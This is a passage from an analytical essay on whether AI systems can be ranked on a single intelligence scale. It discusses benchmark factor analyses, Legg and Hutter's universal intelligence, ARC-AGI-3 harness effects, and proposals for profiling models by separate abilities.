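The formula works fairly well. On average, it accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. The capability estimates also predict models' time horizons, which are not part of the benchmark set. A model's time horizon, as estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that the model completes at a stated success rate. The capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while the typical single benchmark accounts for 62%. Capability estimates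 and time horizons both rise with every generation of models, so some of this agreement would be expected anyway, but combining many benchmarks evidently cancels out some of their individual quirks.

### "Claudiness"

The formula's errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies train their models for different strengths.

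Epoch's Greg Burnham had already looked for such patterns in essentially the same data in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). He used principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis that finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the variation. The largest component was close to the single capability score. The second-largest component separated models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from models with the reverse profile. He called this component "Claudiness" because Claude models tended to score high on it.

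Two models with the same overall score can therefore be at opposite ends of the Claudiness scale, which matters to anyone choosing between them for a software team. But Claudiness may not reflect anything deep about how abilities are related. If it comes from one company choosing to concentrate on coding, it could fade within a year or two of that company deciding to work on vision.

### Counting the factors

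Psychologists were among the first to run factor analyses on language models. In 2023 Burnell and three colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained the scores better than one. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and got a result much closer to Spearman's general factor. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to reason about new problems.

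A sample of 29 models is very small for 27 tasks, which may explain some of this disagreement. The number of factors also depends on the rule for when to stop extracting them. Maimon and colleagues (2026) applied a lenient rule to 60 models and 44 benchmarks and found eight factors.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) has by far the largest sample, with 4,395 models that anyone can download. It uses their scores on 19 tasks from one benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm or counting objects. The tasks correlated at 0.64 on average. The largest of five factors accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and a model's size (the number of adjustable values inside it) explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for size.

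The evidence for this is mixed. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the positive correlation between scores remained. In Kearns's preferred statistical model, which includes size, the largest factor's share drops from 72% to 41%. But that model also stretches out score differences near the top and bottom of the scale, and doing that without including size gives 41% too, so the drop can't be evidence about size.

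Kearns also predicted models' scores on tasks left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 3.6 using size alone, 1.5 using components of the other scores without size, and 1.2 using Kearns's own model. Larger models tend to score higher, but a model's other benchmark scores predict its performance much better than its size does.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They see this uniformity as a weakness of the benchmarks, which may all be measuring much the same thing.

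They therefore gave ten models versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a grid of shapes. When the grids were shown as images, the models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with their averages on standard benchmarks. With at most ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence of a gap in the general factor. The average across all three tests correlated with the standard benchmarks at 0.86.

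In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that the general factor has already peaked. Across the nineteen models with scores on all five of his core benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. When he split models by release period, using four of the benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that developers have begun to specialise, particularly in step-by-step reasoning.

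This is plausible, but the 92% comes from eight models and the 64% from four. With four models, the first component must account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are, and one unusual model can change the result completely. The paper also reports 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks at one point, but six benchmarks make only 15 pairs. The abstract gives the number of benchmarks as eight, which does make 28 pairs. Krakauer calls the statistical conclusions provisional.

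The percentages in these studies aren't directly comparable either. The 75% and the 90% are shares of all the variation in scores, while Kearns's 72% is a share of only the variation that the tests have in common. That share depends on how many factors the researcher extracts. If the researcher extracts only one, it accounts for 100% of the common variation by definition.

### Zhu's two tests

The most informative analysis so far is *One Capability or Many?*, in which Zhu (2026) asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that other benchmarks don't. Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, with numerical thresholds, before collecting the data. (The evidence for the order is a set of file timestamps, which put the plan 59 minutes ahead of the data.)

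The scores come from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The company runs every model itself under the same conditions. The leaderboard had 548 entries, each for one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Zhu kept the 421 entries with enough scores, but the main results come from only the 96 of these that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues used the same leaderboard, so the two analyses aren't independent.

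Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. They cover professional tasks, command-line jobs, banking procedures and customer service with software tools. The other eight include science questions, research-level physics, coding, long documents and following instructions.

Zhu first looked for a separate factor for paid work and didn't find one. All twelve benchmarks correlated positively with one another, at 0.79 on average. Zhu used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep, comparing each factor's strength with what random numbers would produce. A factor's strength is its eigenvalue, measured in units of one benchmark's variation, so the total across all factors is 12. The first factor had an eigenvalue of 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random data might reach. The second had 0.91, below the random level of 1.57, so only the first factor passed the test.

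When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. After an adjustment for release date, the three factors roughly corresponded to practical work, academic knowledge and hard physics. They correlated strongly with one another, so they look more like variations on general capability than separate abilities.

In the other test, Zhu hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from their scores on the other eleven. One version used a single number, the model's average on the eleven. Another used the model's scores on three factors, which Zhu recalculated each time without the hidden benchmark. Zhu fitted each prediction on four-fifths of the models and checked it on the rest.

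The average alone accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, which is very good for one number. The three factors raised this to 81%. They reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the error that the average left, on a scale where guessing the same middling score for every model gives an error of about 1. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four work benchmarks, but the improvement for the customer-service benchmark might be due to chance.

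This result depends on how the computer learns to make predictions. A linear method multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A tree method asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model's knowledge score is above some cut-off, and predicts the average score of the models that gave the same answers. Using three factors instead of the average changed the error as follows:

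| Method | Type | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Linear | 0.037 |
| Elastic net | Linear | 0.036 |
| Gradient boosting | Trees | −0.18 |
| Random forest | Trees | −0.23 |

The minus signs mean that tree methods did much worse with three factors than with the average. Tree methods need a lot of data because each question splits the sample into smaller groups, and here they had fewer than 80 models to learn from. Even with only the average, they predicted less well than ridge regression. So the reversal probably reflects the small sample more than the models' abilities. Still, Zhu's plan didn't say which method would count, and the positive result would be more convincing if it had.

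Near-duplicate benchmarks also made the prediction test somewhat easier. When Zhu hid one command-line benchmark, a harder version of it was still among the eleven. A set of factors can give that version extra weight, which a plain average can't do. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four work benchmarks at once would be a stricter test, but didn't run it.

The three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the work benchmarks. So a single number leaves out information about nearly every kind of test in the set, not just tests of paid work.

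### Why both results can be true

Researchers may find only one factor in the scores even though three factors predict them better, because the other factors can account for little of the variation. Suppose that models differ in general ability with a standard deviation of 20 points, and in a "tilt" with a standard deviation of 5 points, which raises a model's coding scores and lowers its knowledge scores by the same amount. The variances are 400 and 25, so general ability accounts for 94% of the variation the tests share. Anyone looking for factors in a small sample could easily miss the tilt.

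Tilt accounts for little of the variation among all models, but it can account for the whole difference between two models with the same average. Suppose two models both average 60, one with a tilt of +5 and the other with a tilt of −5. Based on their averages, we would expect them to do equally well on a new coding test, when the true gap is 10 points. Someone who also knows each model's tilt can predict the gap.

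Parallel analysis is also especially likely to miss a small factor when the first is very large. In Zhu's data the first factor accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units, leaving 2.47 for everything else. A second factor would have needed about 64% of that remainder to pass the threshold of 1.57. It had 37%, which is a lot for one of the eleven remaining patterns. The one-factor result therefore means that Zhu couldn't confirm a second factor by a strict standard with 96 entries, which isn't evidence that no other factors exist.

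### Why this factor isn't like human *g*

In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in test scores. It looks even stronger in AI models, partly because researchers test old and new models together. Vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size would also correlate strongly in a group of children aged four to sixteen, because all three increase with age. IQ tests avoid this by comparing people with others of the same age.

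Suppose models gain 20 points a year on both coding and biology, but the two skills are otherwise unrelated, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 5 points among models released at the same time. The scores will correlate at 0.92 across models released evenly over three years, but not at all among models released in the same week.

Real models aren't as extreme as this. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points fell just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set beforehand, so Zhu reported the hypothesis as failed. The confidence interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The stopping rule still kept one factor after the adjustment, which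 suggests that models released around the same time also differ in general capability.

Newer models score higher largely because they are better, so the date effect is real. But two skills can improve together because companies are working on both, even if neither skill depends on the other. A ranking that covers three years of models mostly shows which ones are newer, which someone choosing between this month's models already knows.

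Models are also alike in ways that people are not. Krakauer points out that they learn from overlapping internet text, that each is an attempt to improve on its predecessors, and that companies train with known benchmarks in mind. Most also share the same basic design. Thomson's model of overlapping processes fits this rather well, since two benchmarks will correlate if they draw on the same training text, even if no general ability connects them.

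Ho and colleagues checked for one of these influences, deliberate training for particular benchmarks, by comparing benchmarks that major AI companies have reported results on with benchmarks that they haven't. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress at the recent rate. Chance could easily explain that difference. Such training therefore doesn't seem to distort the overall index much, though a company can prepare for a type of test without reporting a score on it.

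A leaderboard also provides less evidence than its number of entries suggests, because the same model may appear at four effort settings and a company's successive models tend to be similar. Zhu repeated the analysis with one entry per model, which left 89 with complete scores. The first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, so repeated entries hadn't created it. Ranking the scores, which is also reasonable, gave 94.5%, and rescaling them gave 91.8%. The general factor is clearly dominant in these data, but such a large change from a small difference in the sample suggests that its share can't be meaningfully reported to a decimal place.

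### Which benchmarks get into the set

The single number depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues give the example of splitting one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty, which gives it about twice the weight even though the models haven't changed. If researchers publish ten mathematics benchmarks for every one about conversation, mathematics will dominate the index even though nobody decided that it matters ten times as much. Ho and colleagues think their own set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

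They also dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, each time recalculating how fast the best models were improving. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a handful of benchmarks. But every random selection comes from the same 38 benchmarks, so the check can't detect a bias in the full set. For example, it wouldn't reveal whether the set lacked any benchmark that involves calming a frightened patient.

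Practical constraints can exclude a whole kind of ability from an analysis. Zhu had one benchmark that used images, but few models had scores on it. Requiring it would have reduced the 96 complete entries to 66 at most, so Zhu left it out of the main analysis. That was reasonable, but it means the factor describes performance on text. The analysis would not have revealed a weakness like Astra's with everyday pictures.

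Benchmarks also contribute little to a general factor once they become too easy. When every leading model scores above 90%, hardly any variation remains for the factor to explain, just as an ability that all people share equally contributes nothing to *g*. The set of useful benchmarks therefore keeps changing, and general factors from 2023 and 2026 may summarise quite different skills.

### What the single factor can and can't support

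The evidence supports using one number to rank similar models on similar tests. A company that needs a model for a new text-based task in science or coding could reasonably start with the models near the top of Epoch's index. Zhu found that a plain average accounts for 77% of the variation on a hidden benchmark, which is a fair indication of how well this would work, at least for tasks similar to those in the set.

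A single index score is less useful for choosing among the top models. When Ho and colleagues wrote in 2025, the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is roughly four months of progress. When scores are that close, a model's particular strengths can easily matter more than its overall rank, as they do when a software team compares Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Zhu therefore recommends reporting the separate benchmark scores alongside the index.

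The factor also can't show how a model will do on abilities that no benchmark in the set measures. The nearest thing to social ability among Zhu's twelve benchmarks is dealing with simulated customers, and none of them tests whether a model can report its own internal states. Pearce's opponents therefore can't use the general factor to argue that these abilities accompany the measured ones, and Pearce can't use it to argue that they don't. A good test of comforting people might correlate with the other benchmarks at 0.9 or at 0.1, and the only way to find out is to give it to the models.

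Adding one such test wouldn't be enough, because factor analysis can't distinguish an ability that only one test measures from noise in that test. Zhu's prediction method has the same limit, because it can only predict a hidden benchmark from related ones. Researchers would need several tests of the ability in different formats, as they do for social intelligence in people, and would have to give them all to models released at about the same time.

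## Whether any single scale of intelligence can be justified

A general factor depends on which tests researchers include, so a critic can always name an ability they left out. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid this problem by including every test that a computer could run. Their paper presents the strongest formal case for putting all minds on one scale.

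### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter compared many definitions of intelligence and summarised them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a program, and an environment is whatever responds to it. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result and earns money if it guessed right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head, but a good agent will notice if they are biased and change its guess.

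An agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summing over every environment *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, and Υ(*π*) is its score.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
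- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. Agents that make this kind of inference well on average score higher under this weighting.

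The formula gives sensible results in clear cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude program that repeats whatever has earned a reward before would score higher. AIXI would get the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

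No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that turning the definition into a practical test isn't straightforward. But a definition can be correct even if people can only estimate the quantity it defines. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, but they suggest that people might not do much better than some machine learning algorithms, because human brains are specialised for information from human senses.

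The choice of weights is harder to defend. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Simplicity may be a good guide to which explanation is true but not to which environments matter. A hospital ward full of frightened patients would presumably take a much longer program to describe than a coin game, so the ward would have almost no weight. An agent could therefore be very bad at dealing with people and lose very little of its score. Pearce makes a similar complaint about IQ tests.

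### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language. They point out that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, because a programmer can put the same translator in front of each one. Ten extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a long file. But the formula halves a weight for each extra bit, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times smaller.

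Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this can reverse the ranking completely. One of their constructions works roughly like this:

1. Take any reference machine and see which of two buttons its version of AIXI would press first.
2. Multiply all the environments' weights by 0.001, which is about the same as making every program 10 bits longer.
3. Give the remaining weight of 0.999 to an environment that pays nothing, ever, to an agent that presses AIXI's button first, and the maximum reward to an agent that presses the other one.

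AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and a program that can only press the other button scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that any program for choosing actions, even one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score under some reference machine. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

Supporters can reply that nobody would choose such a contrived machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive a definition from how easily different machines simulate each other, but proved that his method has no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

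Despite this result, some rankings are more reasonable than others. Weights based on any ordinary programming language would probably still place a flexible learner above Deep Blue. The choice of language matters more when each agent outperforms the other in many environments, as with GPT-6 Astra and an ordinary adult. Legg and Hutter still had to choose how to weight the tests, even though they avoided choosing which ones to include.

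### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC benchmarks, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can give a system almost any skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, accounting for what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how unfamiliar the tasks were. If two programs start with the same knowledge, and one masters a new game in 20 rounds while the other needs 20 million, the faster learner is more intelligent by this definition, even if they end up playing equally well.

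ARC Prize similarly defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark gives players no instructions, so they have to discover the rules and goal of each game. The score depends on how many actions they take compared with people. ARC Prize set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public.

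AI models improved on this test very quickly. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. With the harness that suits it best, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency.

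Astra was less efficient with money. The test at that setting cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, so the same money would have bought about 1,350 human attempts, far more than there are games. ARC Prize treats efficiency as part of intelligence, so its *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost. But a single efficiency score requires deciding how many dollars an action is worth, which is another choice of weights.

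The action count also starts when the game does, so it leaves out everything Astra learned in training, just as it leaves out the years of experience people bring to the games. Chollet's definition is supposed to adjust for prior knowledge, but outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's training resembled these games. Astra's result is good evidence that it can work out unfamiliar rules quickly, but weaker evidence about how efficiently it learns overall. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached general intelligence.

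### One model with several scores

The software around a model can affect its score more than the model's own settings do. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so badly. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

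OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found a large effect too when it tested Astra both ways:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. Scores from the standard harness are better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, while the others are a better guide to how a model performs with the tools its developer built for it.

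Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra got 62.7%. That is still a huge improvement, but well short of a full score.

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, was the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. This would be a trivial gain over the earlier Astra's score with OpenAI's memory features, but a large gain over its score with the standard harness.

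The same thing happens outside puzzle games. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with an improved version. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the median time also fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. A single scale for AI therefore has to specify whether it ranks models or models combined with particular software.

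### Whether the weights are arbitrary

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel use nearly the same definition of intelligence as Legg and Hutter, but reach the opposite conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (February 2026), they describe intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Their argument against a single scale is roughly:

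1. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
2. Combining its results into one number requires a list of task types and a weight for each.
3. No list or set of weights is uniquely correct. For any plausible formula, there is another that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.
4. So any single scale of general intelligence is partly arbitrary.

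More complicated formulas don't justify a single scale, even if they heavily penalise serious weaknesses, because someone still has to choose the penalty. Using people as the standard doesn't justify one either. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, so a human standard favours tasks that suit humans.

A small example shows how much this argument proves. Suppose three systems take tests of mathematics, vision and conversation:

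| System | Mathematics | Vision | Conversation | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60.0 | 72.0 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 70 | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| C | 95 | 75 | 72 | 80.7 | 86.4 |

B beats A with equal weights, and A beats B when mathematics gets 60% of the weight, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect.

But people don't have to agree on exact weights to rank A and B. B ranks higher if mathematics gets less than 40% of the weight, and A ranks higher if it gets more than 50%, however the rest is divided. Between those figures, the result depends on how the remaining weight is split between vision and conversation.

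C beats both others under every set of positive weights, because it has the highest score on each test. It would also still lead if the tests were marked differently, as long as better answers still got higher marks. So some comparisons don't depend on which weights we choose.

One system is less likely to beat another on every ability as the list of abilities grows. If abilities were unrelated and there were no ties, the chance that one of two systems led on all of them would be 1 in 4 for three abilities and 1 in 512 for ten. The chance is much higher when abilities are correlated. AI models' benchmark scores correlate strongly, so a single ranking is easier to justify among similar models than between a model and a person.

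Leike and Hutter proved that no agent clearly wins against another if the list includes every environment that a computer can describe. If two agents behave differently, there is a first situation in which they choose different actions. Some environment will reward one choice forever and punish the other, and another environment will do the reverse. These environments are artificial, so C's lead still means something, but it depends on the list of tests, and C might be unable to do a task that isn't on the list, such as loading a washing machine.

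Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is weaker when they apply it to people than when they compare different kinds of mind. They cite Gardner's view that human abilities correlate poorly, but the evidence contradicts this for several of his intelligences.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence *familiar* to the extent that it resembles our own. It can be outwardly familiar, in how it behaves, or inwardly familiar, in how it works. A chatbot may be outwardly familiar in conversation but work quite unlike a brain. A *strange* intelligence has a pattern of abilities that we aren't used to, and may combine superhuman performance with mistakes that few people would make.

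Laurente-Ticong reports that in a test with simulated humanoid robots, GPT-6.2 Astra came first of nine models, with 71.0 points out of 100. It could play a toy piano, and all nine models steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly. Yet none got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they put only five dishes in a rack in 90 trials. Grasping was a persistent problem, so some of the failures may be due to the robot's hands or controls. Still, few people would predict this pattern from a person's abilities.

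A system can make absurd mistakes and still understand something, though critics often treat such mistakes as proof that it understands nothing. For example, an image-recognition program can give a completely wrong label to a photograph after a change too slight for people to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite research by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People also make predictable mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

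Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore think that neither one absurd error nor one high score settles how capable a system is. They are right, but researchers still shouldn't ignore errors. If a model keeps failing at a task when testers change the format, wording and software, that is good evidence that it lacks the ability. A high score is a guide to a system's other abilities only if researchers have found that the abilities correlate in AI systems, not just in people.

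### When a composite score is useful

Defenders of a single scale can point out that people routinely use composite numbers, such as consumer price indexes. Doctors give a newborn 0 to 2 points for each of five signs, including heart rate and breathing, and add the points to get the Apgar score.

These numbers work because they have a purpose. A price index weights goods by how much households spend on them. If a household spends 20% of its budget on food and 80% on rent, and food rises by 10% and rent by 2%, its costs rise by 3.6%. The Apgar score has simpler weights, but it helps staff judge a baby's condition quickly, and researchers can check whether babies with low scores do worse.

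The comparison works for AI when a user's needs determine the weights and the user can check the result. If mathematics makes up 60% of a company's work and vision and conversation 20% each, the company has a good reason to prefer A to B, and it can check later whether A did the work better. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, because they say general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest.

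The comparison fails when there is no such purpose. No budget shows how much vision should count when we ask whether Astra or an adult is more intelligent. A composite score is also a poor guide when strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. A robot that scores 71 overall is no use to someone who only wants their laundry done if it can't do laundry. Buyers should set a minimum score for each essential task before looking at any average.

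### Generality in place of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that researchers stop trying to measure intelligence in AI and measure generality instead. They separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests:

- **Generality:** AI systems should do well on a broad range of tasks.
- **Stability:** A fixed set of tasks can represent what matters.
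- **Realism:** Intelligence is a real property inside the system that explains its success.

They think only generality is needed. In their thought experiment, engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo, and can aim for good results in all three without believing in an underlying "athletic intelligence". Like Thomson's model, this is a good argument against assuming that a high average comes from a single inner cause.

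Their evidence that intelligence benchmarks are poor guides to usefulness is weaker. They compared models' scores on earlier ARC puzzles with rankings from LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and found that they didn't match well. But users may vote for a pleasant tone or a confident answer, so the mismatch could be a problem with the votes.

Dhar and colleagues first define generality as a model's average performance on tasks drawn from some mixture *Q*, then argue that an average isn't enough. Suppose that tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 10. Model X solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while model Y solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50%, but X is much more predictable.

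To capture this difference, they calculate how widely a model's successes are spread across the range of difficulty, and define generality as 1 divided by that spread. X has a spread of about 3.2 and Y about 6.5, so X is about twice as general.

This measure of generality can't replace a capability score. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a spread of only 0.29, so it scores as about eleven times as general as X, although it can do far less. Researchers would need to report at least two numbers, one for generality and one for capability.

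Dhar and colleagues also argue that testing on many tasks gives better guarantees about new ones. With 100 tasks instead of one, the guarantee is about ten times as tight. But it covers only new tasks from the same mixture, *Q*, and someone has to choose that mixture, which raises the problem of weights again.

The difficulty scale also requires choosing whose difficulty to measure. Dhar and colleagues define difficulty by the resources a task requires, but these depend on who is doing it. Loading a washing machine is easy for most adults and was impossible for all nine models in the robot test, while research mathematics is easier for Astra than for most adults. A model could therefore look erratic on a scale based on human effort but orderly on one based on the performance of other models.

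## Describing an AI system by a profile of abilities

Since no set of weights is right for every purpose, researchers could report a system's abilities separately and let readers apply their own weights. They would still have to decide which abilities to list, how to test them and what to compare the results with. Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 make these decisions differently. Only two have produced full profiles of real models, and those models are now old.

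### Scoring models on ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities adapted from CHC theory, the standard map of human abilities, with up to 10 points for each. A system with all 100 points would be an AGI.

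Each broad ability contains narrower ones with their own points. For reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction (2 points), understanding other minds (2) and planning (1). It got 2 points out of 4 for finding the rule behind a set of examples, and none for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, which was worth 1. That makes 7 out of 10. The full results are:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
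|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can score a system using the best tests available at the time. Developers can't easily train a model for a test that isn't fixed in advance. But two people may score the same system differently, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

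A score of zero also doesn't mean that a model has none of the ability. GPT-4 scored zero for understanding other minds, presumably because it fell short of the standard for an educated adult, yet it solved 75% of Kosinski's false-belief tasks.

The zeros for long-term memory storage are the most striking result. The tasks in this category include recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation, summarising a draft novel that the user shared the day before, and sticking to a format agreed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the models to people with amnesia. Developers work around the problem by giving a model a very long record to read each time, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions", and argue that long records take a lot of computation and don't work for tasks that take days or weeks.

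How much the zero score matters depends on whether such aids count as part of the system. Someone who asks for her grocery list doesn't care whether the model remembered it or looked it up. A company that wants an AI system to get better at a job over several months may care a great deal, because keeping notes doesn't improve a skill as well as practice does.

The project's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-6 Astra has no official score. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest memory is still a weak point. At maximum effort, Astra scored 36 points higher when the software preserved its earlier reasoning, although the benchmark's games test memory within a single session, not over weeks.

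### Comparing a system with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw on neuroscience and cognitive science, as well as psychological testing, to list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

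They define the faculties by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. They also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, so a system that keeps good notes could do well on memory tests. The exception is a tool that defeats the purpose of a test. For example, a system that looks up a historical date on the internet has demonstrated search, not memory.

Their procedure has three stages:

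1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be unpublished and varied in format and difficulty, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty, and plot the ten percentages.

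Scoring each faculty by the percentage of people a system outperforms gives the faculties a shared unit, because beating 90% of adults means the same thing for each. But the scale ends at 100%, so it can't distinguish a system that is slightly better than everyone in the sample from one that is vastly better.

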